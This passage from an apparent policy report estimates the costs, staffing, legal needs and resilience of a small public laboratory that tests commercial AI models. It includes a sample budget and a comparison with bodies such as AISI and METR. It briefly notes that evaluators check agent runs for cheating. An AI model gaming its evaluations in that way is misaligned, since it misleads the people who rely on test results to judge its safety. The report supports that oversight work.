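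Records of incidents are more scattered. The OECD's monitor relies on news reports, and developers publish their own accounts on their websites. A better database would link each incident to the exact version of the model and to earlier tests of it, so readers could see which tests had missed the problem. It would also need a private section for model answers that might help someone make a weapon.

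### What serious testing costs

In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) put the median cost of running one agent on eight of these benchmarks at about $800.

The newest models cost more to test. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, a full run of the Artificial Analysis index on Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940, twice as much as for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8. Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of about $4,400 per model in 2025, but they ran different tests, so the comparison is rough.

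Repeating tests to see whether a model is reliable multiplies the cost. In one customer-service benchmark, performance fell from 60% on a single try to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight tries. Hugging Face calculated that running all of HAL's tests eight times would have cost about $320,000. By April 2026, HAL had paused tests of new models to work on reliability.

Spending more doesn't always give a better measurement. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and agent program scored 40% for $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171. A laboratory with little money should try several agent programs on a few tasks before paying for a full run.

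It can also stop repeating a task once the result is clear enough, as AISI's free tool optstop does. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports trials in which optstop saved between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts without affecting the scores. Those trials used public benchmarks with many repeats, though. For tasks at which a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, optstop requires more data, because a single success may be what the tester is looking for. So it will probably save less on tests of dangerous abilities.

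Some of those tests now use hundreds of millions of tokens. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, gives a good reason to pay for them anyway. Model capabilities that are very expensive to use today usually become cheap soon, so a costly test gives some warning of what many more people will be able to do.

### Staff and pay

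People who can test AI models can earn more outside government. METR advertised a job running evaluations, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, at $286,000 to $503,000 a year. US federal pay tops out at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the pay cap for most government workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*.

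British salaries are lower still. AISI's *Expression of Interest* offered £65,000 to £145,000 for red team roles, and The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Security Research Engineer* (2026) offered £45,505 to £51,241. AISI can partly make up for lower pay with early access to unreleased models and ample computing power, which universities can rarely match.

High salaries don't completely solve the problem. METR says its base pay competes with the top developers', yet it still warns that limited capacity may make it skip some releases. The American centre, CAISSI, has a different problem, as none of its six teams was hiring according to the careers page it updated on 30 September 2026.

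LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) recommends a reserve of outside experts whom the government could call up in a crisis, since keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would cost too much. A reserve would suit an emergency such as the theft of a model. But leading developers now release models so often that a testing laboratory needs a permanent core staff. It could use the reserve for rarer skills such as virology.

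### A budget for a small public laboratory

Suppose a public laboratory wants to publish results on every major model within two weeks of its release, using only the access that a large customer can buy. It might see 24 major releases a year. METR measured at least 17 models between late June 2025 and early May 2026, and left out several others. Each release would get the same four kinds of work:

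- 1,000 ordinary agent attempts, about as many as METR runs per model. At $10.85 each, the cost per task in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, they come to $10,850.
- 100 very long attempts of 200 million tokens each. Agents mostly reread what they have already seen, so suppose that 95% of the tokens are rereading at 25 cents per million, 3% are new input at $10 per million and 2% are output at $50 per million. Each attempt then costs $307.50, and all of them cost $30,750.
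- 300,000 short conversations, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000. With 500 tokens in and 900 out, at the same prices, each costs five cents, or $15,000 in total.
- Marking by a second AI model, and reruns when something breaks. Allowing half as much again for these adds $28,300.

That comes to $84,900 per release, which is probably an overestimate because it assumes every model costs as much as Claude Fable 5.1, one of the most expensive.

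The laboratory would have 21 staff. Nine would run the tests in three teams of three, because releases sometimes coincide, as on 22 September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them. Another six would write new tests, three would look after the software and its security, and three would manage the laboratory. The Institute for Progress, a policy group in Washington, estimates that a technical post in government costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200.

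| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 21 people at $350,000 | $7.35 million |
| Use of commercial models | 24 releases at $84,900 | $2.04 million |
| Outside specialists, such as biologists and nurses | 10,000 hours at $100 | $1.00 million |
| Legal advice, publishing and other overheads | 10% of staff costs | $0.74 million |
| Chips for open-weight models | 32 high-end chips, rented all year at $2.50 an hour each | $0.70 million |
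| Total | | About $11.8 million |

This is about $490,000 per release, within the range that Brundage and colleagues give for one first-level audit. CAISI's yearly appropriation is $10 million, though the Institute for Progress puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million by including part of a government loan. AISI has about $80 million. Britain could therefore pay for this laboratory with 15% of what it already spends on AISI, while the United States would have to give CAISI more money or drop some of its other work.

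Other estimates suggest the total is realistic for such a limited job. The Institute for Progress estimates that monitoring AI and running evaluations would cost $13.7 million a year, and a centre that does everything the White House has asked of CAISI would cost $84 million. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a larger centre with its own high-security computers, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

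Staff pay and the number of very long attempts per release are the two assumptions that affect the cost most. Paying the 18 technical staff the middle of METR's advertised range would add about $3.6 million. Making 1,000 very long attempts per release instead of 100 would add about $10 million. The laboratory might want more than 100 because a model that fails 100 times in a row could still have a success rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, a criminal who can afford 100 attempts would probably succeed at least once.

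The two-week deadline is tight but possible. METR could in theory finish its 1,000 or so runs in about a day, but it usually needs at least one to two weeks because it has to learn how the new model behaves, restart runs that break and have several people check for cheating. The laboratory would have little time to ask the developer about an odd result. It should publish what it has after two weeks and mark anything doubtful as provisional.

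### What money can't buy

The budget pays for tests of models that are already on sale. A larger budget would not let the laboratory test a model that a company keeps for its own staff, or read the records of a release decision, unless the company agreed. Private auditors have the same difficulty, and the UK government reports that firms may withhold information for commercial reasons or because they don't know how much is safe to share. The laboratory therefore needs a right of access like the one Europe's AI Office has.

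A law is also needed to make developers keep old versions, because they gain little from letting outsiders find faults in models they no longer sell. Legislators could require developers to keep every released version for, say, ten years and to run it on request for approved testers, who would pay for the computing. The same law should cover important internal models, such as the one that METR could not rerun after the Hugging Face attack.

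The laboratory's staff would also need protection from lawsuits and account bans. Many of its 300,000 short conversations would look like abuse, and a company could close the account on the second day of a two-week test. A safe harbour in law would be more dependable than one in a company's policy, which the company can change.

### If a government or a company pulls out

| Part | If a government withdrew | If a company withdrew |
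|---|---|---|
| Testing software | Other people could go on using and improving it | Testers would have to replace any of that company's tools they relied on |
| Secret test questions | Questions held only by that government would be out of reach | The questions would survive, but nobody could try them on the company's closed models |
| University computing | Machines would need a new funder | Universities would lose any computers or credits it had donated |
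| Queries to a closed model's insides | A voluntary service could continue | The service would end, unless a law required it |
| Dated and retired versions | Open-weight copies would survive, but a legal duty might lapse | Closed versions would disappear, unless a law required the company to keep them |
| Store of results and incidents | Copies elsewhere would survive | Old results would survive, but there would be few new ones |

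Inspect would probably survive the loss of AISI. AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists its licence as MIT, which lets anyone copy, change and share the code. More than 240 people have contributed to it, and its creator, JJ Allaire, has founded his own organisation, Meridian Labs. METR and Apollo Research also have strong reasons to keep it working. They would still need to agree on who checks new code, and that work might cost a few salaries a year.

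Public computing is more fragile, because the same government pays for NDIF and for much of the National AI Research Resource. Researchers could move the software and the open models to another country's machines within weeks, but would have to find the money first. Secret test questions are easier to protect. If universities in two or three countries each held an encrypted copy, no single government could end the tests by closing an office.

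It's much harder to prepare for a company's withdrawal, since nobody else can supply its model. HAL runs on Microsoft's computers and keeps its logs with a commercial service. A determined team could replace both, but it could not replace Claude or ChatGPT. If Anthropic or OpenAI closed a laboratory's account, the laboratory would have only its old results unless a hospital or newspaper with its own account agreed to send the laboratory's questions. That would produce fewer answers and might break the company's terms.
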